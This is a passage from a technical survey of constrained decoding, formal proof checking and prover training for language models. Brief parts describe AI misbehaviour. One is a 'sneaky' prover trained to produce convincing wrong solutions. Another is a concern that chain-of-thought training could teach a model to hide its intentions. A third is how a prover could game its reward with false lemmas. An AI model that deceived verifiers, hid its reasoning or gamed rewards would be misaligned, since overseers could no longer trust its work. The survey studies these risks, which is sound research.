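Masking out invalid text can't by itself explain this drop. With the same prompt, masking never makes a permitted text less likely, so a model that writes a correct and valid entry 91.5% of the time without a mask should do so at least as often with one. The mask may have been stricter than the validity test, for instance by fixing the spacing or field order. In Biagiola and colleagues' TOML experiment, forbidding one optional space was enough to ruin a strong model's results. The prompts may also have differed. The prompt that Ray prints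 doesn't list the required fields, yet every unmasked entry contained exactly those fields, so the model must have received further instructions.

The problem Ray identifies is real whatever its cause. A developer who switched on the schema would have seen no change in validity while half the meetings came out wrong. But the experiment is weak evidence that removing forbidden tokens damages a model's reasoning, and a third model, SmolLM2 1.7B, gave more right answers with the schema than without it.

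### The same prompt with and without a mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the instruction and the mask separately. They compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format, then kept that prompt and added a mask. The tasks were MATH-500, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. If an output broke the format, they still tried to extract the answer.

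On average over six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these it was already present without the mask. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the prompt. The table gives the average results for six of the ten models, with changes in percentage points relative to free-form answers:

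| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |

The three closed models in the table performed no worse when the prompt requested a format. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that structured output doesn't inherently hurt performance and that developers can remove any loss through training. All three are smaller, cheaper models, so the result doesn't depend on the most capable systems.

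In some cases, the mask lowered scores much more than it did on average. On MATH-500, SmolLM3 3B lost 11.9 points when the prompt requested JSON and 22.8 when the mask enforced it. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on MATH-500 when the prompt requested XML and 59.4 when OpenAI's servers enforced it, but it gained 2.2 points with enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues treat the XML result as a fault specific to that model, but for a developer who needs XML, it would matter far more than the average of 1.6 points.

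Nguyen and colleagues, whose proof about permitted texts appeared earlier, reach a more favourable conclusion about masks. They tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten as problem solvers and one to extract answers. In each comparison, they changed only the mask, keeping the prompt and required format the same. The models reasoned either inside a JSON field or in free text, before writing the answer as JSON.

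Enforcing only the format made little difference to models that already followed it. Qwen3 8B scored 75.6% on Last Letter with JSON reasoning, with or without the mask. The largest improvements came from models that had broken the format. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% once the mask enforced the JSON format and required a non-negative integer, because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs had the required form. Some models had put correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which Nguyen and colleagues counted as a failure. That rule is reasonable if the receiving program can't read such blocks, but the gain from correcting these failures doesn't reflect better reasoning.

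Validity constraints helped more consistently. With free reasoning on Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a format constraint, and 71.0% with a validity constraint. This 17.4-point gain was the largest. But the validity constraint specified the answer's exact length (four letters, or eight in a version with eight names), much as the AIME constraint specified the answer's range.

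In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, this information corrected slips in copying out an answer that the model had already found. In one case, the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but without the mask it gave the answer as "oya". The mask didn't let it stop after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". In another, the mask removed the spaces from "H E N E". Tam and colleagues' answer extractor would have accepted some of these answers without a mask, so the constraint would have improved scores less with their extractor.

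Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. With the forced opening "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5 27B improved from 81.9% to 84.3% on AIME 2026, but Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The smaller model's drop amounts to an average of two fewer correct answers per run on the 30 problems, and scores varied by several points between runs. This is better evidence that such a constraint doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

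A gap between JSON and free text remained even when the mask enforced the format in both. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 1.8% when it reasoned inside JSON and 53.6% when it reasoned in free text. The gap was smaller for Qwen3.5 27B, which scored 92.7% in JSON and 94.7% in free text. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompt, not the mask. The results for Qwen3 8B support this explanation, because its JSON scores were the same with and without the mask. The explanation can't be tested for Llama 3 8B, because none of its unmasked JSON answers counted as right, which leaves no meaningful score to compare with the masked one.

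All the schemas in these experiments were also very simple, with an answer field and at most one other field. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with both long reasoning and complex formats still need testing.

### Measuring each effect separately

The studies look less contradictory once we list what changed in each comparison:

| Comparison | Instruction | Mask | Room for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
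| Tam and colleagues: text and JSON mode | Changed | Changed, if JSON mode uses one | Changed when the answer came first |
| Kurt: JSON with and without a mask | Same | Changed | Same |
| Banerjee and colleagues: free reasoning and a mask throughout | Probably changed | Changed | Changed |
| Ray: JSON requested and enforced | Possibly changed | Changed | Possibly changed |
| Lee and colleagues: free-form and requested format | Changed | Same (none) | Reasoning moves into the format |
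| Lee and colleagues: requested and enforced format | Same | Changed | Same |
| Nguyen and colleagues: with and without a mask | Same | Changed | Same |

The large losses appear mostly when the instruction or the room for reasoning changed. When only the mask changed, the average effect ranges from a small loss to a gain, though Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 nano are an exception.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, so their unmasked models lost few points for formatting errors. Nguyen and colleagues counted these answers as wrong, which gives the mask more errors to remove. Nguyen and colleagues' proof also assumes the reasoning stays the same, while Lee and colleagues' masks covered the reasoning as well as the answer and could change it, so an average loss of 1.6 points is compatible with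 the proof.

Researchers broadly agree that, in practice, a model should reason before giving a formatted answer. Tam and colleagues found that having a model answer in text and then convert the answer to JSON gave almost the same accuracy as text alone. Banerjee, Reddy and Ray all let the model reason before they apply the constraint. Lee and colleagues report that separating reasoning from formatting recovers most of the lost accuracy, either with a second pass or with a hidden reasoning phase before the output. Even Kurt, who defends masks, put a reasoning field before the answer. His pattern for text answers allowed at most 250 characters of reasoning, which was enough for joining four letters but would be far too little for a competition problem.

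To find the cause of a loss in a particular system, a developer could run the same problems under four conditions:

1. The model reasons and answers in ordinary text.
2. The prompt asks for JSON with a reasoning field, and there is no mask.
3. The prompt stays the same, and a mask enforces the JSON.
4. The prompt and the mask both leave out the reasoning field.

The difference between conditions 1 and 2 is the effect of the instruction, the difference between 2 and 3 is the effect of the mask, and the difference between 3 and 4 is the effect of having no room to reason. Scoring every output both for a right answer in any form and for a right answer in the required form would show how much of each effect is due only to formatting.

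### From JSON to logical steps

A JSON mask lets the model reason in its own words inside a text field, whereas a mask like LogicGuide's restricts the reasoning itself. Results for format constraints are therefore little evidence about the effects of masks like LogicGuide's, and Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee that such masks are harmless. The closest category in their experiments is the reasoning constraint, which requires a five-word opening. That is much less restrictive than requiring every step to be a valid inference.

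Banerjee and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out good results with logical masks. A derivation can have any length, so the set of permitted outputs is infinite, and the derivation can serve as a scratchpad. On the street map, suppose one rule permits "y is reachable" whenever x is reachable and a street leads from x to y. Each valid step then records another reachable place, so the model can search the whole map. This works only if the logic can express the intermediate results. A guess, a plan or a note that an approach has failed isn't a valid inference, so a strict logical mask would exclude it. LogicGuide lets the model write these in English between the formal blocks, much as CRANE does outside its delimiters.

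Of these experiments, CRANE's test on FOLIO is the closest to formal logic. Small models translated 203 English problems into first-order logic, and a theorem prover checked the results. One mask enforced the prover's grammar throughout but allowed free reasoning in comments. Llama 3.1 8B translated 32.0% of the problems correctly when it reasoned without a mask, 39.4% with this mask, and 46.3% with CRANE. The share of translations that the prover could parse rose from 57% without a mask to about 86% with either method. A mask can be more useful for a logical language than for JSON because small models make more syntax errors in the logical language. But these masks checked only the grammar, so they would have let the model write an invalid inference.

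Asking a model to write in a logical notation may reduce its accuracy more than asking for JSON. JSON is common in training data, which may be why recent closed models can use it without losing accuracy, and most logical notations are much rarer. A small test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar wording also lowers accuracy. They asked models to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", then used a mask to forbid both words and allow only alternatives such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. The prompt asked for words that the mask forbade, so accuracy might fall less with a logic whose vocabulary the prompt explains.

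A logical mask also gives the model much more help than a rule about the length of an answer. Each list of valid next steps contains deductions the prover has made, so a rise in accuracy may reflect the prover's work as much as the model's reasoning. Researchers could separate the two by having a model write the same formal steps from the same prompt with the mask on and off, a test that LogicGuide's main comparison did not include.

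## Costs in fluency, coverage and computation

Formal constraints can make a model write awkward sentences, leave questions unanswered or take much longer, even if it solves as many problems as before. Researchers measure these effects separately from accuracy.

### Measuring fluency

*Fluency* is how natural a text reads, regardless of whether its claims are true. Researchers ask people or language models to rate it, or calculate a score from probabilities. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) has a language model rate fluency from 0 to 4, ignoring factual content. Its example of a 2 is "The results was showing that experiment succeed good". On this scale, "Penguins fly south in autumn because all birds can fly" should get a 4, although it is false. A correct line of a resolution proof, such as (−1 + 2), is not a sentence.

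The usual calculated score is *perplexity*. A scoring model, often GPT-2, reads a text of T tokens, and software computes

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(s_t | earlier tokens))

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A lower perplexity means a more predictable text. One forced word can raise perplexity considerably. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10, and lowering one of those probabilities to 0.0001 raises the perplexity to about 20.

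Predictable text isn't always good text, though. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage of repetitions was among those with the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports a perplexity of 9.03 for Mistral-7B's rewritten texts and 23.69 for the human originals. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines perplexity with a count of distinct word pairs so that repetition lowers the score.

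### How a forced word can spoil a sentence

Most research on fluency under logical constraints concerns rules about wording. In the CommonGen benchmark, a model receives a few words, such as "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", and has to use them all in one plausible sentence. As a formula, the rule is a series of clauses joined by "and", each listing the permitted forms of one word:

(ball or balls) and (dog or dogs) and (mouth or mouths) and (run or runs or running or ran)

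*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) introduced a search method for generating text that satisfies a logical formula, such as one requiring certain words. The method keeps several partial sentences at once and penalizes those that leave clauses of the formula unsatisfied. Without constraints, a version of GPT-2 trained for the task used about 80% of the required words.

Including required words in a sentence is easier than keeping the sentence fluent. Given the four words above, an older method called GBS produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape." By the time the search added "mouth", the sentence had no natural place for it. *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) added a look-ahead step, in which the model continues the sentence a little before each word is chosen, to estimate how likely the missing words are to appear. This method produced "A dog running with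 a ball in its mouth."

In another of their examples, the model is about to name a season in a sentence that still needs the word "snow". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "summer" a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.2, and that the probability of "snow" appearing soon afterwards is 0.01 for "summer" and 0.3 for "winter". If the two probabilities have equal weight, "summer" scores 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 and "winter" scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The search picks "winter", and "snow" then fits naturally. The probability of "snow" appearing soon is a rough estimate of the probability that the model will go on to satisfy the rule unaided, which ordinary masking ignores.

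Lu and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 sentences per method. Raters could agree, be neutral or disagree that the sentence was well written, presumably for 3, 2 or 1 points.

| Method, with GPT-2 trained for the task | Required words used | Language quality |
|---|---|---|
| GBS | 97.4% | 2.06 |
| DBA, another older method | 97.5% | 2.23 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 2.54 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 97.6% | 2.68 |

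All four methods met the constraint about equally often, so most of the awkwardness in the older methods came from the search rather than the constraint. People didn't rate unconstrained sentences, so the table doesn't show whether the best method still reduces fluency somewhat.

GeLaTo, the method in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), calculates how likely a partial sentence is to satisfy the rule instead of guessing. It trains a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate GPT-2. It then computes the exact likelihood under the simpler model and uses the result to adjust GPT-2's probabilities. Its successor Ctrl-G, from *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), applies the idea to inserting text into a story, and it met every constraint in the test. Its human evaluation also counts how many texts both obey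 the rule and score above 3 for quality, so a system can't do well by producing nonsense that obeys the rule.

Later work has raised quality further while keeping the guarantee. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), a standard hidden Markov model and a new method, LTLA, both satisfied every CommonGen constraint. LTLA raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences, from 0.290 to 0.321.

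The rule can also make a sentence less natural. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) used Ctrl-G to write short sentences about people's jobs. When a sentence needed only one descriptive word or another, mean perplexity was 20.31. Requiring two kinds of word in a sentence of 8 to 15 words made the sentences less predictable, as in "The architect was confident and supportive in their leadership". Unconstrained GPT-4o had a perplexity of about 65, but this is not good evidence that it writes worse than Ctrl-G.

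*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) covers diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing it from left to right. A constraint method called DINGO raised the perplexity of one such model, LLaDA, from 23.9 to 222.8 and made its output incoherent. The paper's own method, DIFFINITY, satisfied 92.9% of constraints with a fluency rate of 35.8, compared with 46.0 for its base model without constraints.

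### Reasoning that first-order logic handles badly

A rule about wording at least has an exact definition. Much ordinary reasoning doesn't fit first-order logic at all, or fits only after somebody has changed its meaning:

- *Vagueness.* Sixty days' notice is reasonable, and one day less never seems to make the difference. If we write both claims as premises, sixty steps prove that no notice at all is reasonable. A cutoff at 30 days avoids this, but then 29 days is unreasonable by definition.
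- *Likelihood.* Most birds fly, so a bird called Pingu probably flies. If we learn that Pingu is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion. In first-order logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion.
- *Analogy.* A drug that helped mice may help people. The argument becomes valid if we add "whatever helps mice helps people", but that premise is false.
- *Value judgements.* Prices and delivery times don't entail that a company should choose the cheaper supplier. Someone has to add a premise about how much price matters.

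Adding a premise can make each of these arguments formally valid, but the disputed part is then in the premise, which a proof checker accepts without examining. Rules for generation have a similar limit. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that properties such as style, safety and persona have no simple logical definition because they depend on the meaning of the whole text.

A developer can respond with a more tolerant logic, by abstaining, or by certifying only part of an answer.

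| Response | What the user receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant logic | An answer with a degree of support | The result is weaker than a proof, and somebody must supply the starting numbers |
| Abstention | Only answers with a complete certificate | Many questions get no answer |
| Partial certificate | A complete answer with some certified steps | The conclusion may depend on unchecked steps |

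Non-Axiomatic Logic can express "most birds fly" as a frequency, such as 0.8, and a confidence. A checker can confirm that numbers derived from these follow the logic's rules, but not that 0.8 was the right frequency to start from. TRACE estimates how likely the finished text is to have a property, such as a given style, and shifts the token probabilities accordingly. This can steer a model towards a property that nobody can define, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will have that property.

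Partial certificates suit answers that mix calculation with judgement. In the sentence "The tenant gave 45 days' notice, which exceeds the contract's minimum of 30 and is reasonable", a checker can certify that 45 exceeds 30 and leave the reader to judge whether the notice is reasonable. The green tick has to be attached to the comparison alone, because a tick beside the whole sentence would suggest that the software had also proved the judgement.

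### When abstaining is worth it

Whether to abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and no answer earns 0. In Feng and colleagues' test of VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter puzzles, the model gave about 303 right answers and 97 wrong ones. Keeping only the answers whose chains passed would have left about 170 right and 11 wrong, with 219 puzzles unanswered. The scores are

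answer everything: 303 − 97k

answer only after a pass: 170 − 11k

Abstaining scores higher once k exceeds 133/86, or about 1.5. On the tax questions, where a pass was rarer and less informative, the threshold is about 3.7. That figure is rough because only about seven wrong answers passed. A tax adviser might still prefer a system that abstains, but a student looking for hints would not.

A stricter gate usually lowers coverage and raises precision further. In Perrier's results, the strict gate accepted runs on fewer problems than the relaxed one, and a larger share of those runs were right. But the final answers, chosen by voting, did not become more precise. About 139 of 140 were right with the relaxed gate and 108 of 112 with the strict one. Developers should therefore measure precision on the answers users receive.

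Developers of constrained decoding software face the same choice. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on thousands of real JSON schemas. It defines a system's *compliance rate* as the share of accepted schemas for which the output is valid. A system that accepts 80 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 60 has a compliance rate of 75%. One that accepts 40 and produces valid output for 39 has a rate of 97.5%, but cannot handle the other 60. The closed systems from OpenAI and Google were more like the second example, with low coverage and very high compliance. Geng and colleagues infer that these companies support only the features they can enforce reliably.

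### The time a mask takes

Constraint software takes time to compile the rule, track its state and build each mask. Geng and colleagues measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on one graphics processor. The table gives median times for schemas that describe function calls. The last column gives the time for a 100-token output, calculated from the previous two columns.

| System | Compiling | First token | Each later token | 100 tokens |
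|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a mask | | 0.10 s | 15.4 ms | 1.6 s |
| Guidance | under 0.01 s | 0.24 s | 6.4 ms | 0.9 s |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 30.0 ms | 3.2 s |
| Outlines | 3.48 s | 3.65 s | 30.3 ms | 6.7 s |

Guidance was faster than the model alone because some text has only one legal continuation. If the schema requires the field name "answer" next, the software can insert it without running the model for each token. This explanation makes sense for JSON, which has a lot of fixed text, but the benchmark appears under the Guidance project's own account, so an independent comparison would be useful.

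Inserting text to save time can change what the model writes next, because the software may split the inserted text into different tokens than the model would have used. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) calls the resulting change in later probabilities "tokenization drift".

*XGrammar* (2024) avoids most of the delay from constrained decoding. It checks many tokens in advance and stores the results, then does the remaining work on the CPU while the GPU computes the model's next probabilities. The paper describes the result as "zero overhead", but this holds only while building the mask of allowed tokens takes less time than running the model.

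How much masking slows generation depends heavily on the grammar. In tests that included programming languages, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) measured between 0.03 and 0.65 seconds per mask for XGrammar. If the model needs 15 milliseconds per token, a mask that takes 0.3 seconds makes generation about 20 times slower. The delay is negligible on a subset of SQL, where *GRID* (2026) reports a median of 3.6 microseconds for its own engine and 6.6 for llguidance, the strongest competitor it tested.

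Compilation time matters more when the rules change often, as they do for an agent that receives new tools during a task. *XGrammar-2* (2026) cuts compilation from over a second to about 10 milliseconds. Developers measured all of these figures on their own engines, using different grammars and hardware, so the figures can't be used to rank the engines. They do suggest that masks for JSON now take little time to compute and that complex grammars can still be slow.

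### Prover calls and extra tokens

A prover usually requires more computation than a grammar. In Ma and Hu's pigeonhole experiment, for example, generation slowed as the proofs grew. When a prover checks finished steps, failed attempts take up most of the computation. Liu and colleagues' Safe uses five chains and allows 16 proof attempts per step, so a question whose chains each had ten steps to check could require up to 800 attempts. Lean's check of a completed proof accounts for little of this computation.

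Formatting can also increase token use. Because most of the accuracy loss in Lee and colleagues' experiments came from the request for a format, many developers let the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues write that using a second model for the formatting nearly doubles token use. The increase comes from reading, since the second model has to read everything the first one wrote, as *Thinking Before Constraining* explains. Nguyen and colleagues' table doesn't show this increase because it counts only the tokens that the models write, about 174 per problem for the two-step method with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. Reading is faster than writing because a model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

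Starting the mask only after the reasoning avoids the need for a second model. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this late switch added fewer than 15 tokens. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the average rose from 176 to 188.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that with a late switch, a model that uses up its tokens before it switches to constrained output gives no answer. A separate limit on reasoning tokens would leave room for the answer. Constraining from the start doesn't remove the problem. Lee and colleagues' masks raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, and truncation at the token limit is a likely reason for the remaining failures.

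### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Training a model to write checkable solutions can also make it less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found this conflict using school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Their verifier was a small language model, not a formal checker, but the same conflict could affect models that write certificates.

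When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

They then trained a *prover*, which writes solutions, against the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions higher if their answers are right.
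2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as those of the starting model. The prover solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 60% to 80%.

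The reward may explain part of it. Let v be a solution's score minus the average score for the same problem. In the helpful role, the prover receives

- v if the answer is right and v is positive
- −v if the answer is wrong and v is positive
- −1 if v is zero or negative, whether the answer is right or wrong

A right solution slightly below average therefore earns −1, which is less than the −0.4 earned by a wrong one with v = 0.4. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that always put correctness first, but the verifier then did not become steadily harder to fool. They note that the training made one text serve as both the model's working and its explanation, which might have exaggerated the tax.

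Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so making the solutions checkable lost almost no accuracy. A single model trained with Kirchner and colleagues' method was right 22.3% of the time. However, that model had no room to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

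If the solver is wrong, keeping its answer fixed forces the translator to present a wrong answer. A learned verifier might accept a persuasive presentation of that answer, but a sound proof checker would reject any proof of a false statement from true premises, so the translator would fail visibly.

### Prose for the reader and a certificate for the checker

The same separation can preserve fluency, because the model could write ordinary prose for people and a separate certificate for the checker. Nobody would need to read the certificate's awkward notation, and the chain of thought wouldn't have to be written for either people or the checker. Kirchner and colleagues think this also helps safety, because training the chain of thought to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions.

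The certificate and the prose may disagree. Suppose the certificate proves that a customer can return an *unopened* item within 30 days, but the prose reads "You can return it within 30 days." The checker accepts the certificate, and a customer with an opened box gets the wrong advice. Kim and Lee's translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases, but the test compared only final answers, and two texts can share an answer while differing in their conditions or reasons. Asking another language model to compare the texts helps, but it brings back the problem of fidelity.

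A fixed program can remove the risk by writing the prose from the certificate. For the last step of the penguin proof, it might print "Pingu can fly, because Pingu is a bird and every bird can fly." The wording then matches the formula as long as the program is correct, but a long proof in this style is tedious to read. A reasonable compromise is for the program to write only the conclusion and its conditions, and for the model to explain them underneath in text clearly marked as unchecked. The customer would then see the word "unopened" even if the explanation left it out.

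## Training models with a proof checker as judge

Developers can train a model against a sound proof checker, which accepts no invalid proofs, instead of a learned verifier like that of Kirchner and colleagues. A proof checker needs no human labels and can grade far more attempts than people could. In Tan's first experiment with Dafny, its verifier ran about 200,000 times. But the model learns to satisfy the checker, so what it learns depends heavily on the theorems and specifications developers supply.

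### Rewarding whole proofs

The simplest reward is 1 if the checker accepts a proof and 0 if it doesn't. LogicGuide's self-improvement used the verdict as a filter, so the model imitated only confirmed solutions. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In a common method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i with reward r_i receives an *advantage*:

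A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt a score of 1.5 and each failed one a score of −0.5. Training then makes the tokens of the successful proof more likely and those of the failed proofs less likely.

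If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p. As Tan notes, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

If a model has probability p of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.01. Whole-proof rewards therefore work best on problems that the model sometimes solves.

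They also can't show where a proof went wrong. If the last of twenty tactics fails, the first nineteen get the same negative advantage.

### Marking each tactic

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, add a reward for each tactic. Here is a short proof that fails at the end:

```
theorem t (x y : ℤ) : x = y → y = 3 → x * y = 9 := by
  intro h1
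  intro h2
  omega
```

The first two tactics turn the conditions x = y and y = 3 into hypotheses. The third, `omega`, handles linear arithmetic on integers. It can't deal with a product of two variables, so Lean reports an error. The tactic `simp [h1, h2]`, which replaces both variables with 3, would have finished the proof.

The method turns Lean's output into rewards as follows:

1. Lean parses the proof, and the software lists the tactics in the order in which the model wrote them.
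2. Lean marks the tactics that produce errors. A tactic without an error is a valid step, even if the proof as a whole fails.
3. The first tactic with an error counts as failed, and so does everything after it, because the model wrote the rest on top of an invalid step.
4. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the others score −0.1.
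5. The software subtracts the group's success rate from each score. It adds the result to the proof's overall advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic.

Kim and Yun chose the first token because it usually belongs to the tactic's name, which determines how the proof continues. If one of the four attempts succeeded and the proof above was one of the failures, its tactics receive these values:

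| Tactic | Lean's verdict | Score | Score minus 0.25 | Total at first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `intro h1` | Accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| `intro h2` | Accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| `omega` | Error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.85 |

Kim and Yun's formula penalizes the accepted tactics in a failed proof almost as much as the tactic that failed, although they write that the method does not penalize accepted tactics. The accepted tactics can still gain from other attempts, since each tactic in the successful proof gets 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 at its first token.

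### What the tactic rewards added

Kim and Yun trained two provers with 7 billion parameters, each with and without the tactic rewards. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts. In each pair, the first figure is for whole-proof rewards alone and the second is for whole-proof and tactic rewards together.

| Prover | Attempts | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
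| STP-Lean | 32 | 55.7 → 57.1 | 17.4 → 18.6 |
| STP-Lean | 64 | 57.9 → 59.2 | 19.0 → 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 32 | 55.3 → 56.3 | 16.8 → 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 64 | 57.4 → 57.8 | 17.6 → 18.5 |

The tactic rewards added between 0 and 1.4 percentage points. Kim and Yun also report a larger gain of 2.5 points, but that is relative to STP-Lean before any reinforcement learning. Many of the results have standard deviations of 0.5 points or more, so some of the eight differences could be due to chance, although none is negative. The method requires almost no extra computation, because Lean has to process every tactic anyway.

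One of Kim and Yun's control experiments suggests that Lean's verdicts on individual tactics account for only part of the gain. They gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score, −0.1, whether or not Lean had accepted it. STP-Lean then proved 57.7% of miniF2F in 32 attempts and 58.7% in 64, about the same as with the full method. On ProofNet, it scored about one point lower than with the full method. Much of the improvement on miniF2F may therefore come from giving extra weight to the first token of each tactic.

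The time limit on proof checking also affects what the model learns. Kim and Yun counted a proof as failed if Lean took more than 15 seconds to check it. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, but limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that a shorter limit teaches the model to write concise proofs.

### Rewarding progress

A tactic can be valid and still be useless. In one of Kim and Yun's examples, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the task is to find every function f on the integers that satisfies

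f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b

The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, which failed. Lean had accepted all the substitutions, but they give facts about particular values of f, and the theorem concerns every integer. GPT-3 had the same problem with LogicGuide when it kept deriving irrelevant facts about Alex.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, reward a measure of progress instead. Their model proves in Lean that programs meet their specifications, and it begins by breaking the theorem into smaller lemmas. A proposed set of lemmas has to pass two tests:

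- Lean must accept a proof that the lemmas together imply the theorem.
- A program tries random inputs on each lemma and must not find a counterexample.

The second test is necessary because a false lemma can imply anything. Without it, the model could earn a reward by replacing a hard theorem with an impossible one. Random testing can miss a rare counterexample, but the model still has to prove each lemma later.

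If a set of lemmas passes both tests, its score depends on how much simpler they are than the theorem. The software counts the logical and program operators in each statement. With d for the theorem's count and d_i for the count of lemma i, the score is

1 − (T / d) × log Σ_i exp(d_i / T)

or 0 if this is negative. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the most complicated lemma matters most, and T controls the smoothness. In one example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. If T were 1, the score would be 1 − 8.31/18, or about 0.54.

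Operator counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short statement like Fermat's last theorem can be very hard to prove, but they give the model feedback before it has completed any proof. Li and colleagues describe the benefit of reinforcement learning as modest, because the model had already learned most of its skill by imitating examples from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Formal checks inside ordinary reasoning

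These methods start from a formal theorem, whereas *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works with problems in ordinary language. The model writes a reasoning step in English and then a short program that checks it. An interpreter runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. For example, in the problem about Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana, a check can show that "Diana is above Bob" does not follow, and the model can then change its answer.

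The training has two stages:

1. *Imitation.* DeepSeek-R1 writes four solutions to each problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 divides correct ones into steps, writes a check for each step and predicts its result. Software runs the checks. If a result differs from the prediction only in form, a model rewrites the English to match. If it differs in substance, the solution is dropped. About 85% of a sample of 9,162 solutions survived, and the model trained on about 14,000.
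2. *Reinforcement learning.* The model makes eight attempts at each of about 3,500 harder problems, and GRPO compares their rewards.

A well-formed response earns 1 point for its structure, then gains 3 points if the final answer is right or loses 3 if it is wrong. Faults such as excess length lead to small deductions, and malformed responses receive larger penalties.

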